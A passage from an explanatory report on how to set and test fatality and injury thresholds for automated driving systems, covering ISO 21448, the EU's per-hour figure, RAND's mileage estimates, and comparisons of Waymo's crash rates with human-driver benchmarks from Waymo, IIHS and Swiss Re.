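The threshold for positive risk balance is about 20 times as high as the one for MEM. The MEM figure depends on how much people ride. For someone who rides only 500 miles a year, it would be 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 0.05, even in the same car. ALARP and MEM limit the risk to one person, while the human death rate counts everyone killed, so the rows don't strictly measure the same thing. *Risk Management Core* (2023) notes that comparing a system's residual risk with acceptance criteria is not straightforward because the criteria come in several units.

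Junietz and colleagues applied the principles to German motorways and considered the results consistent, but acknowledged that the range was broad. They also report that people accept about a tenth as much risk when they have not chosen it as they accept at work, and a tenth of that from major technologies such as nuclear power. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, an analysis of German city traffic, likewise finds that users of automated vehicles tolerate the most risk and that other road users need the strictest limits. This supports a separate threshold for pedestrians and cyclists, who would otherwise be subject to a limit based on the risk that passengers tolerate.

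ISO 21448 lets the manufacturer choose the principle for setting the threshold, so the manufacturer can choose the most convenient one. An outside assessor should therefore ask which principles the manufacturer considered, what threshold each led to, and when the manufacturer made the choice.

### The EU's figure of one death in 10 million hours

The European Commission's 2022 regulation leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, who must consider accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote suggests 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death in 10 million hours, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that doing so creates no unreasonable risk.

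To convert the figure to miles, one multiplies 10 million hours by the vehicle's average speed:

| Average speed | Miles per death | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph, such as a slow shuttle | 100 million | 1.0 |
| 25 mph, such as a city robotaxi | 250 million | 0.4 |
| 60 mph, such as a motorway truck | 600 million | 0.17 |

A per-hour threshold would allow the shuttle to kill six times as many people per mile as the truck. That is reasonable if passengers' time on board is what matters, but less so if the shuttle replaces faster vehicles on the same route. A manufacturer could also improve its result by counting hours when the vehicle is stationary at the kerb with the system on, so the threshold needs a definition of "operation".

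At 25 miles an hour, the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles equals 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours. Myers and Saigol estimated 1.7 fatal crashes per 10 million hours for Britain. The EU's figure therefore looks lower than the average for human drivers in either country, though these comparisons are rough because the roads and speeds differ. Aircraft makers have to meet a much lower limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, but that limit applies to each type of failure separately, and one such failure can kill everyone on board.

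The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) acknowledges in its guidance that the figure comes from aggregated accident data and does not reflect how competent and careful drivers perform. The regulation calls for manufacturers to consider those drivers where data exist, so a manufacturer that simply adopts the footnote's figure has only partly followed it. The JRC adds that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice, and that manufacturers may consider the public's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles.

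### From a limit on harm to a limit on behaviour

Because deaths are so rare, an annex to ISO 21448 shows how to turn a limit on harm into a limit on a hazardous behaviour that happens more often. It multiplies the rate of the behaviour by three probabilities, namely that someone is exposed to it, that nobody manages to control the situation, and that the outcome is severe. Solving for the behaviour gives

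*allowed rate of behaviour = accepted rate of harm / (P(exposure) × P(no control) × P(severe outcome))*

Suppose needless braking may cause at most one death per 100 million miles. Also suppose that another car is close enough behind to be at risk in one in ten cases, that its driver fails to avoid a collision in one in ten of those, and that one collision in a hundred kills someone. Needless braking then causes a death in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, cases. Dividing 100 million miles by 10,000 gives the threshold, which is at most one needless braking every 10,000 miles.

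The answer is only as good as the probabilities:

| Assumption | Needless braking allowed |
|---|---|
| Probabilities as above | Once in 10,000 miles |
| 3% of collisions kill someone, not 1% | Once in 30,000 miles |
| All three probabilities twice as high | Once in 80,000 miles |
| All three probabilities half as high | Once in 1,250 miles |

If the estimated probabilities are all double their true values, or all half, the limit is off by a factor of eight. Errors of this size are easy to make. If the 1% came from 5 fatal collisions among 500, the true share could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.3%, and the limit between once in 3,200 miles and once in 23,000 miles. As Betschinske and colleagues note, the calculation doesn't account for this uncertainty. An engineer could allow for it by using the upper end of each range.

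Putze and colleagues find three more basic faults in the formula. One is that each probability depends only on the step just before it. The chance that a collision is fatal appears as P(severe outcome | no control), regardless of what the vehicle did or where. But needless braking at 70 miles an hour leads to worse collisions than at 20, so an average probability over all collisions will be too low for a vehicle that does most of its needless braking on motorways.

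The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, but several can cause the same harm. Putze and colleagues give the example of an automated car behind a truck with sheets of ice on its roof. Falling ice can hit the car if it follows too closely, or if it keeps its distance but swerves badly when the ice falls. If the overall limit is one death per 100 million miles and each of ten hazardous behaviours is allowed that full rate, the vehicle can meet every individual limit and still cause ten deaths over that distance.

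Finally, the annex takes the three probabilities from field data, as if they were the same for every vehicle, but an ADS's own driving affects them. An ADS that drives mostly on motorways, or works only in traffic jams or behind another vehicle, will spend more time behind trucks than the human drivers in the data did.

Their correction adds up every known combination of a triggering condition (the ice falls), a behaviour (the car swerves) and a hazardous event (the swerve puts it in the ice's path):

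*P(harm) ≤ Σ P(trigger) × P(behaviour | trigger) × P(event | behaviour, trigger) × P(harm | event, behaviour, trigger)*

The sum is an upper limit because it counts a harm twice when two combinations cause it together. It is therefore conservative for the combinations on the list, but it leaves out harm from any others. Using it also makes the work much longer, because each probability depends on the system and needs either its own evidence or a reason why none is needed.

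### How far to drive without a death

Suppose deaths happen independently of one another and at a constant average rate of *A* per mile. The chance of driving *d* miles without a death is then exp(−A × d). A fleet exactly at the threshold should have only a small chance, α, of passing by luck. Setting exp(−A × d) equal to α and solving for the distance gives the formula in ISO 21448:

*d = −ln(α) / A*

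For 95% confidence, α is 0.05 and −ln(α) is about 3. With a threshold of one death per 100 million miles, the fleet must drive about 300 million miles without a death. If the test allows one death, the fleet must drive 474 million miles, the distance at which a fleet with a death rate exactly at the threshold would have a 5% chance of at most one death.

| Deaths allowed | Distance | Chance of passing at the threshold | At half the threshold rate | At a tenth of it |
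|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million miles | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 474 million miles | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 630 million miles | 5% | 39% | 97% |

The test that allows no deaths is the shortest, but a fleet twice as safe as the threshold requires would fail it nearly four times in five. Its developer therefore has reason to pay for the longer test, provided it decides to do so in advance. If it starts the 300-million-mile test and switches to the 474-million-mile version, which allows one death, only after a death occurs, a fleet at the threshold has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

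ISO 21448 sets no required confidence level, and its example uses 67%. For the same threshold, this shortens the distance to about 111 million miles, but a fleet exactly at the threshold would pass one time in three. At 99%, the distance is 461 million miles, about four times as long. (Betschinske and colleagues give a factor of 4.6, which would fit a starting point of 63%.) Because the choice of confidence level can change the distance several times over, a safety case that reports the distance without it is incomplete.

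People often misread 95% confidence as a 95% chance that the fleet is safe. Suppose 100 fleets take the test, and a fleet passes only if it has no deaths. Ninety have a death rate just above the threshold, and the other ten have a rate one-tenth of the threshold. On average, about 4.5 of the ninety and 7.4 of the ten would pass, so more than a third of the fleets that pass would be unacceptable. The chance that a passing fleet is safe therefore also depends on what else an assessor knows about the vehicle.

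The same formula explains why developers like the decomposition into behaviours. To show at 95% confidence that a vehicle brakes needlessly no more than once in 10,000 miles, they need 30,000 miles without such an event, whereas testing the fatality rate directly would take 300 million miles without a death. A few test cars can drive 30,000 miles in a month or two. But this driving would not test whether one collision in a hundred is fatal, so nearly all of the reduction in mileage depends on the three assumed probabilities.

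### Counting injuries

Direct testing is much easier for injuries. Suppose the fleet that drives 20 million miles in a year, where the reference driver would have 20 injury crashes, has 5. The best estimate is that it crashes 75% less often, but the low count could be partly chance. The upper bound is the average at which 5 or fewer crashes would happen only 5% of the time, which is 10.5, or 53% of the reference driver's 20. The data therefore support, with 95% confidence, the claim that the fleet has at least 47% fewer injury crashes.

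This treats the figure of 20 as exact. If careful drivers would really have had 16, the upper bound would be 66% of their rate, so the result also depends on how well analysts can build the human benchmark.

The fleet could have at most 12 injury crashes and still show that it is safer than the reference driver by any margin. With 13, the upper bound would exceed the reference driver's expected 20. A fleet that is truly a quarter safer, and so averages 15 crashes over this distance, would have 12 or fewer only about 27% of the time. A regulator willing to accept a non-inferiority margin of 20% could allow 15 crashes, but would sometimes approve a fleet slightly worse than the reference driver.

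The same year of driving is less informative about worse outcomes. If the reference driver would have had 4 serious injuries and the fleet had none, the fleet's true average could still be as high as 3. The reference driver would have had 0.1 deaths, so after a year without any, the fleet's death rate could still be 30 times the human rate. When a company advertises "no deaths in 20 million miles", the public learns almost nothing about its death rate.

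### RAND's estimates and the miles driven since

The best-known estimates of the driving needed are from 2016. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, used national human rates of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. They calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to answer three questions with 95% confidence:

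| Question | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the rate no higher than the human one, if the fleet has no such events at all? | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| What is the fleet's rate, to within 20%? | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Is the rate below the human one, if it is truly 20% lower? (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

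At the time, Google's self-driving cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the smallest of the mileages based on deaths and about 500 years to cover the largest. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before selling the vehicles.

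By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered more than 270 million miles without a driver, according to a Fortune article that November. That is more than 200 times Google's total in 2015, and enough to answer all three of RAND's questions about injuries and crashes if the human benchmark is sound. Waymo has presumably passed 275 million miles since.

The evidence on deaths is still limited. The 275 million miles are enough only if there are no deaths, regardless of who caused them. One death would raise the requirement to 435 million miles. Human drivers at the national average would have had about three deaths in 270 million miles, so an equally safe fleet could easily have only one or two by chance. For the other two questions about deaths, Waymo had driven roughly 3% of the required distance.

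But the 11 billion miles apply to a fleet that is only 20% safer. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect, and Kalra and Paddock calculate 215 billion for a 5% improvement. Larger ones take far fewer. Using exact Poisson probabilities, a fleet with a death rate 50% below that of human drivers would need about 1.8 billion miles for the same 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and one with a rate 80% below would need about 580 million. If robotaxis prevent deaths on that scale, a large fleet could show it within a few years.

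Kalra and Paddock also warned that the human benchmark changes over time. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars had improved. If it takes ten years to show that a fleet is safer than the drivers it was first compared with, it may still not be safer than current drivers.

The new mileage does not refute their main conclusion, because Waymo drove it after deployment. Junietz and colleagues argue that aviation has never met such a standard of proof either. Each new generation of airliners at first had a higher fatal accident rate than the aircraft already in service, but had the lowest rate after five to ten years. Junietz and colleagues consider statistical proof before launch impossible and want close monitoring instead, because testers will not think of every dangerous situation. The comparison suggests that a regulator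 should expect autonomous vehicles to be least safe in their first years and should limit how many people are exposed to them during that time.

### Ways to need less driving

Betschinske and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt reviewed methods for reducing the road testing required under ISO 21448's formula. They found that every method had substantial shortcomings and that none could fully replace road tests. They stress that their ratings are subjective. Their worked example is emergency braking, which is much simpler than a whole ADS, so the problems they describe should be at least as serious for a robotaxi.

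Changing the statistical test doesn't necessarily reduce the driving required. A *sequential test* compares two possible rates after each stretch of driving and stops once the data clearly favour one of them. Suppose the fleet's rate is either one death per 100 million miles or half that, with a 5% risk of accepting the worse fleet and a 20% risk of rejecting the better one. The fleet passes after 554 million miles without a death, and each death adds another 139 million. Even with no deaths, this is more than the 300 million miles of the ordinary test. The advantage is that the developer doesn't have to start again after a death.

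Sequential tests can require less driving than the ordinary minimum, but only if the developer accepts a more than 92% chance of failing a good system at 99% confidence. Betschinske and colleagues describe one published proposal that appeared to need less driving. It compared a barely acceptable system with an even worse one, so it no longer limited the chance that an unacceptable system would pass.

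*Bayesian statistics* starts from a prior, a distribution that expresses what analysts believe about the rate before the test, and updates it with the results. With a flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the required distance is the same 300 million miles. With Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, it falls to 192 million miles, only because that prior gives more weight to rates near zero.

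A prior could also include real knowledge, such as the record of an earlier vehicle. This is the most attractive use of the method, and ISO 21448 allows it, but there is no accepted way to decide how much that record should count. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior until there is one.

Measuring something that happens more often reduces the evidence needed by a larger amount. For example, needless emergency braking begins with a false prediction of a collision, but most false predictions don't lead to braking. A developer can estimate how often the system makes false predictions and what share of them causes it to brake, then multiply the two to get the rate of needless braking. If each estimate has 97.5% confidence, the product has at least 95% confidence. However, the share may change with the software, so a figure from an older system may be wrong for the new one.

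*Redundancy* can reduce testing even further. Suppose a car has two separate channels for detecting pedestrians, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. If the misses are independent, both channels fail together once in a million encounters. Demonstrating each channel's miss rate takes about 3,000 encounters without a miss, while demonstrating the combined rate directly would take 3 million. But if just 1% of the misses have a shared cause, such as thick fog, both channels fail together about 11 times in a million. The JRC accepts this kind of decomposition if the manufacturer can use the system's design to establish a degree of independence between the channels. The evidence for independence would have to cover the rare conditions in which both channels might fail, which are also the hardest to find.

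*Extreme value analysis* extrapolates from severe near misses to collisions, and Betschinske and colleagues call it very promising. In studies of human driving, it gave results consistent with accident statistics and needed much less distance than the ordinary test. But the estimates varied considerably with the choice of near-miss measure, and there are no agreed criteria for choosing one.

Test cars can also be sent where trouble is likely. If a car visits difficult junctions ten times as often as it would in service, analysts can weight each event there by one tenth to recover the normal rate. This technique, called importance sampling, works well in simulation. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had applied it to road tests, where a route differs from normal driving in many ways besides the number of junctions. Leaving out roads where the system is certain to be switched off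 is much less likely to distort the estimated rate.

*Simulation* replaces driving as a source of evidence. The JRC describes two forms that approval authorities can accept. In one, the manufacturer simulates many variations of each scenario and weights the results by how often the scenario occurs in the ODD. In the other, the manufacturer runs one software version through complete recordings of earlier trips and estimates the collisions that version would have had.

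Replaying recordings is common practice, and it is useful when only the software has changed. A new camera, or the same camera in a different position, records a different scene, and no published method reliably converts the old recordings. Even when only the software has changed, other road users in a plain recording do what they did on the day. If the new software brakes earlier, the driver behind does not react as a real driver would have.

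Scenario tests, on a track or in simulation, are widely considered more efficient than driving long distances. They are good at exposing known weaknesses, but it is much harder to say how many miles of driving they replace. That requires a measure of how fully the scenarios cover the ODD and a minimum level of coverage that counts as enough. Betschinske and colleagues found several measures but no such minimum. Testers must also assume that results hold between the conditions they test, for example that a car that stops for a child at 20 and at 25 miles an hour will also stop at 22. Research has shown that this kind of assumption does not always hold.

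ISO/TS 5083, a draft technical specification on automated driving, suggests that a Level 3 system needs about as much road testing as the best Level 2 systems, which a driver has to supervise constantly. That may be all a manufacturer can afford, but the amount is not derived from an acceptable death rate.

### Adding up miles from different software versions

All these calculations assume a constant rate, but a robotaxi's rate can change when its software does. Suppose a fleet drives 50 million miles on each of six successive software versions without a death. The total of 300 million miles meets the 95% test for one death per 100 million miles. But the current version has just 50 million miles of evidence, which rules out only rates above six deaths per 100 million miles.

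Pooling can also hide a bad update. Suppose the first five versions average 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles over 250 million miles, and the sixth averages 3 over the next 50 million. The expected total is 2.75 deaths in 300 million miles, or 0.92 per 100 million. That pooled rate is below the threshold, even though the version all passengers now ride with has a rate three times the threshold.

A company that updates its software every few months would never collect enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths if it took the cautious approach of counting only those driven by the newest version. It would also have an incentive to delay safety fixes, since each would reset the count. Miles from older versions are still informative. Developers usually change software to remove known faults, so the newest version is probably safer than the average of the earlier ones. But Betschinske and colleagues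 caution that even small changes can alter a system's behaviour considerably, so that probability is hard to quantify.

One compromise is to pool miles only across updates that meet conditions fixed in advance. A developer could run each new version through the recordings and scenarios that its predecessors faced, and keep the old miles only if the new version has no additional collisions and behaves differently in few situations. A change to the sensors or to how the system plans its path would restart the count. This resembles the FDA's update protocol for IDx-DR, the retinopathy system.

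The analyst could then report one result for all the pooled miles and another for the current version alone. For injuries, the second can be informative quite soon. If a version covers 20 million miles on which human drivers would have 20 injury crashes, its data can be enough to show that it has a lower injury crash rate than they do before it is replaced. The EU regulation helps by requiring each record of a collision or system failure to identify the software version running at the time. To calculate a rate, the analyst also needs the miles driven on each version, which that clause does not cover.

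## Comparing a driverless fleet with human drivers

To judge a fleet's injury count, analysts need to know how many injury crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles. Nobody can observe that number, so analysts estimate it from police records and traffic data, and the choices they make in estimating it can change the result more than chance does.

The best worked example comes from Waymo. On its safety data page, Waymo compares its 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026 with human driving in the same parts of Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault:

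| Outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% fewer |
| Crash with any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% fewer |
| Crash in which any vehicle's airbag deployed | 80 | 437 | 82% fewer |

Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. It had 7 injury crashes with pedestrians where human drivers would have had 93, and 9 with cyclists where they would have had 65, so people outside the car also benefited. These counts are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

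In January 2024, researchers from universities, insurers and vehicle developers met in Washington to discuss how to compare automated vehicles fairly with human drivers. The meeting led to *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), which makes fifteen recommendations for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation. *RAVE Checklist* recommends that analysts match the automated and human driving data as closely as possible, report the uncertainty, and publish enough detail for others to repeat the work. Where some bias remains, it recommends that they test other assumptions or choose the one that makes the automated driving system look less safe. Seven of the fifteen authors worked for developers of automated vehicles, four of them for Waymo. The checklist has prompted work on an ISO specification.

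Waymo's researchers have published their method in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, 2023) covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash.

### What counts as a crash

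Waymo has had to report almost any contact to the US road safety regulator, while most human crash statistics include only crashes that the police recorded. In 41% of the crashes that Waymo reported, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mile an hour. The regulator raised its threshold for minor damage in June 2025, which narrows the difference in reporting.

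Human crash rates also depend heavily on what counts as a crash. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) describes a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco that found 65 crashes per million miles, or one every 15,414 miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, gives a rate of 2.4 per million miles based on police records for the San Francisco area. Some of the ride-hail study's assumptions may have inflated its figure, but most of the gap probably comes from minor contacts that are never reported to the police.

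Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbags, which both kinds of record include. Towing is a less objective measure because fleet operators also tow cars that could still be driven, for instance when a knock has disabled a sensor. *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, an analysis by Doyeon Jang, found 791 crashes in the federal reports in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's vehicle was. If any tow marks a crash as serious, reversing crashes make up ten times as large a share of serious ADS crashes as of serious human ones, but none remain if only the other party's tow counts.

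The analyst must also count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A fleet's crash rate is calculated the second way, because the fleet counts only its own cars and miles. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. This gives 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, so using the first figure as the benchmark makes human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

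Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle, even if the vehicle may have contributed, because police data don't list such vehicles either. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two cars behind it collide without hitting it, neither the robotaxi nor a human driver who did the same would have a crash on record. The comparison is fair, but it can't show whether one causes more of these crashes.

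### Crashes that nobody reports

The US regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police. Waymo corrects its any-injury benchmark for this by dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without the correction the benchmark falls from 3.77 to 2.56, and the reduction is

*1 − 0.67 / 2.56 = 74%*

Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the percentage reduction in injury crashes drops by only eight points, but the number avoided drops from 841 to 513. The other 328 come from an estimate of crashes that police never recorded, which analysts infer from national surveys and insurance data. Waymo acknowledges that this national estimate may not fit the cities where it operates. If people there failed to report half of all injury crashes, the reduction would be 87%.

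The 74% is probably too low because Waymo's count includes injuries that a human driver might not have reported. Teoh and colleagues read the reports of 56 crashes with an alleged minor injury, from all operators, and judged that 31 of them would not normally have led to a police report. Dropping the correction but keeping such crashes in Waymo's count holds Waymo to a stricter definition than human drivers. The airbag result, which uses no correction, avoids most of this problem and still shows 82% fewer crashes.

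### The same roads in the same places

Waymo's benchmark uses police records and mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It includes only passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways, where the company's service had driven few miles.

The human crash rate should be weighted by where the fleet drives. Suppose a city's human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in the centre and 2 in the suburbs, and drive a quarter of their miles in the centre. Their average is 3. If a robotaxi fleet drives three quarters of its miles in the centre, the right benchmark is 5. If the fleet has 4 injury crashes per million miles, its rate is worse than the city average but better than the weighted benchmark.

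The right benchmark can also change as a service grows. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that early driverless testing in San Francisco was in areas with a lower crash rate than the county as a whole. After the commercial launch, passengers took the cars to busier districts, and the benchmark rose to more than 30% above the county's rate.

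The human rates vary far more between cities than Waymo's do:

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% fewer |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% fewer |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% fewer |

Waymo had a higher injury rate in Atlanta than in Phoenix, but its percentage reduction relative to human drivers is larger in Atlanta because the human benchmark there is more than three times as high. San Francisco accounts for 30% of Waymo's miles but 54% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers over the same miles. Without San Francisco, the overall reduction would be 73%.

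Some differences remain uncorrected, including time of day. Crashes are more frequent late at night, but Waymo can't adjust for this because the mileage data are annual averages. If its cars do more night driving than people do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

### How much of the difference could be chance

Assuming the benchmark is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction in all injury crashes is narrow, about 79% to 85%, based on 183 crashes. The interval for serious-injury crashes is wider, about 85% to 99%, because there were only three.

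Results from a single city can mislead when few crashes would be expected there. Waymo lists 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none in those cities. Human drivers would have had about ten in Los Angeles, so Waymo's result there is unlikely to be luck. In Atlanta they would have had about two, and a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have none 15% of the time.

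The intervals cover only chance. The 74% without the correction for unreported crashes lies well outside the interval of 79% to 85%.

The totals also pool all of Waymo's software versions, and only about a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026.

### Cars with nobody inside

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who can be hurt, but a robotaxi on its way to pick up a passenger may have none. In the IIHS sample, 64 Waymo vehicles were in crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police, and 31 of those vehicles were empty.

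Jang measured how much empty vehicles lower the injury rate in driverless crashes. In crashes above a certain severity, someone was injured in 28% of those with a driverless vehicle and 66% of those with a human-driven one, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. When the driverless vehicle had someone inside, the share was 44%, which reduces the gap to 21.8 points. Empty vehicles therefore account for 42% of the gap, but this figure is approximate because occupied trips may differ from empty ones in route and time of day.

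This figure concerns how often a crash injures someone, not how often crashes happen, so it doesn't mean that 42% of Waymo's advantage disappears. In the IIHS data, there was a known or possible injury in 15 of the 33 crashes with an occupied Waymo and in 6 of the 31 with an empty one. If all 64 cars had been occupied and the share had stayed at 15 in 33, there would have been 29 such crashes instead of 21, or 39% more. As a rough estimate, the same increase would raise Waymo's published rate to 0.93 injury crashes per million miles.

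| Assumption | Human rate | Waymo rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| No correction for unreported crashes | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
| Someone in every Waymo car | 3.77 | 0.93 | 75% |
| San Francisco left out | 2.49 | 0.67 | 73% |
| All three changes | 1.69 | 0.93 | 45% |

The assumptions in the last row are deliberately harsh, and there is a good case against each change. For example, having no driver to injure is a real benefit, and San Francisco is part of the service. But even with these assumptions, Waymo has far fewer injury crashes per mile than the average driver.

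Driving without passengers also raises the injury rate per passenger mile. If half of Waymo's miles were empty too, each passenger mile would require two miles of driving, and the injury rate per passenger mile would be about 1.35, or 64% below the benchmark instead of 82%.

### The IIHS study

Teoh and colleagues compared the fleets without correcting for unreported human crashes. They took the reports that operators had filed with the regulator from July 2021 to December 2024, removed duplicates, and excluded incidents that happened on private property, involved a person driving, or weren't crashes. This left 736 crashes across all operators. For each crash, they asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had had no expensive sensors and no well-known company's name on it. At least two of the three researchers had to agree on the answer, and if they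 didn't, all three discussed the case.

Of the 736, 159 were judged to be reportable or possibly reportable crashes, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo. Waymo drove 50 million miles, so its rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, which makes Waymo's rate 68% lower (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). For crashes with a known injury, the reduction was 81%, very close to Waymo's own figure. The pooled human rate weights each area by how much people drive there. Weighting by Waymo's miles instead changes the overall reduction only from 68% to 67%.

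The results by city are less uniform. The last two columns compare the human injury rate in the IIHS data with Waymo's benchmark before the correction for unreported crashes. All rates are per million miles.

| City | Waymo, all reportable crashes | Human drivers | Difference | Human injury rate, IIHS | Human injury rate, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% fewer | 1.36 | 1.33 |
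| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% fewer | 1.75 | 1.69 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% more | 1.44 | 2.21 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% fewer | 1.28 | 4.56 |

The Austin result is almost uninformative because it rests on two crashes. In Phoenix and Los Angeles, Waymo's and the IIHS's estimates of the human injury rate agree closely, even though the analysts calculated them differently. In San Francisco, Waymo's human benchmark is 3.6 times the IIHS figure. Much of the gap is probably due to geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland and the suburbs, while Waymo gives most weight to the dense districts where its cars drive. The IIHS researchers also suspect an error in the official mileage for 2024. Waymo's approach is better in principle, but its largest percentage reduction is in San Francisco, where its benchmark is hardest to confirm.

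The IIHS method depends on subjective judgements about which crashes were reportable. Teoh and colleagues checked theirs against signs of police involvement, which they found in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable, 42% of the possible ones and 16% of the rest. They concluded that their count was, if anything, too high, but about 180 of the 736 crashes showed police involvement, more than the 159 they had counted. The total was higher because most crashes were in the last group. Raising Waymo's rate in proportion would reduce its advantage over human drivers from 68% to 64%.

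The operators also write the crash descriptions. When Jang used a language model to read them, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had struck the other. The descriptions may mislead human readers too. They also leave out facts that operators enter elsewhere on the form. For example, 18% of crashes with an airbag deployment looked too minor to report because the text didn't mention the airbag. Teoh and colleagues avoided this error by counting every crash with a recorded airbag deployment.

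This study comes closest to an outside check, but it isn't fully independent. It uses Waymo's mileage and crash reports, and two of its authors helped write the RAVE checklist with Waymo staff.

### Insurance claims

The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared third-party damage and injury claims against Waymo with those against human drivers. Insurers record these claims whether or not the police attended, so the comparison doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo had nine property damage claims and two injury claims over 25.3 million miles, 88% and 92% fewer than human drivers in the same areas.

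The reduction is estimated from only two injury claims, compared with about 25 expected for human drivers. Its 95% confidence interval is about 71% to 99%, assuming the figure of 25 is exact. Claims also depend on who is liable, so they leave out some crashes that were someone else's fault. For example, a driver who runs into the back of a robotaxi has little reason to claim against Waymo.

The study also tested whether Waymo does well only because its cars are new. The reductions were 86% and 90% relative to human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have more safety features than older cars. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain very little of the difference.

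### From the average driver to a careful one

All of these benchmarks include people who drive drunk, tired or distracted. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) quotes the institute's president making this point about its own result. British law and the UN rules call for a comparison with a careful and competent driver, which an average over all these drivers can't directly provide.

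The published figures can still show how much better than average a careful driver would have to be to outperform Waymo. Waymo's injury crash rate in those figures is 18% of the average driver's, so a careful driver would need to have fewer than one injury crash for every 5.6 that an average driver has. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the threshold is one for every 3.8. The careful drivers in the earlier example of 100 drivers had half as many crashes as the average, so Waymo would easily beat them. Under the harshest assumptions in the sensitivity table, however, Waymo's rate would be 55% of the average, slightly worse than theirs.

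Careful drivers, Waymo included, can't bring their crash rate close to zero because other people still run into them. Front-to-rear collisions between vehicles made up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, and the reduction for this type was only 48%. In the IIHS sample, Waymo's rate of running into the vehicle ahead was 91% lower than that of human drivers, although this estimate rests on two crashes. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but the confidence interval includes zero difference. The data don't show that Waymo gets hit from behind more often than people do, although unusual braking could lead to more of these collisions.

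Researchers have tried to model the careful driver in several ways. Waymo's collision avoidance tests use a driver who is "non-impaired with eyes on the conflict" (NIEON). The model estimates how this driver would respond to a given danger, and Waymo compares its software's response with that estimate. NIEON is useful for individual scenarios, but a driver may be attentive on one street and looking at a phone on the next, and nobody knows how many miles people drive in the NIEON state, so the model doesn't yield a crash rate.

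Noah Goodall estimated a crash rate for a "model driver" who is sober, rested, attentive and cautious. As Scanlon and colleagues describe in their paper on scientific consensus, he used studies that record ordinary people's driving to estimate how much likelier a crash is in all driving than in model driving, then adjusted overall crash rates by that ratio. If ordinary driving were twice as risky as model driving, a benchmark of 3.77 would become about 1.9, and Waymo's 0.67 would still be 64% lower. However, these studies may have too few crashes to estimate the ratio well for rare outcomes such as serious injuries.

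### Deaths

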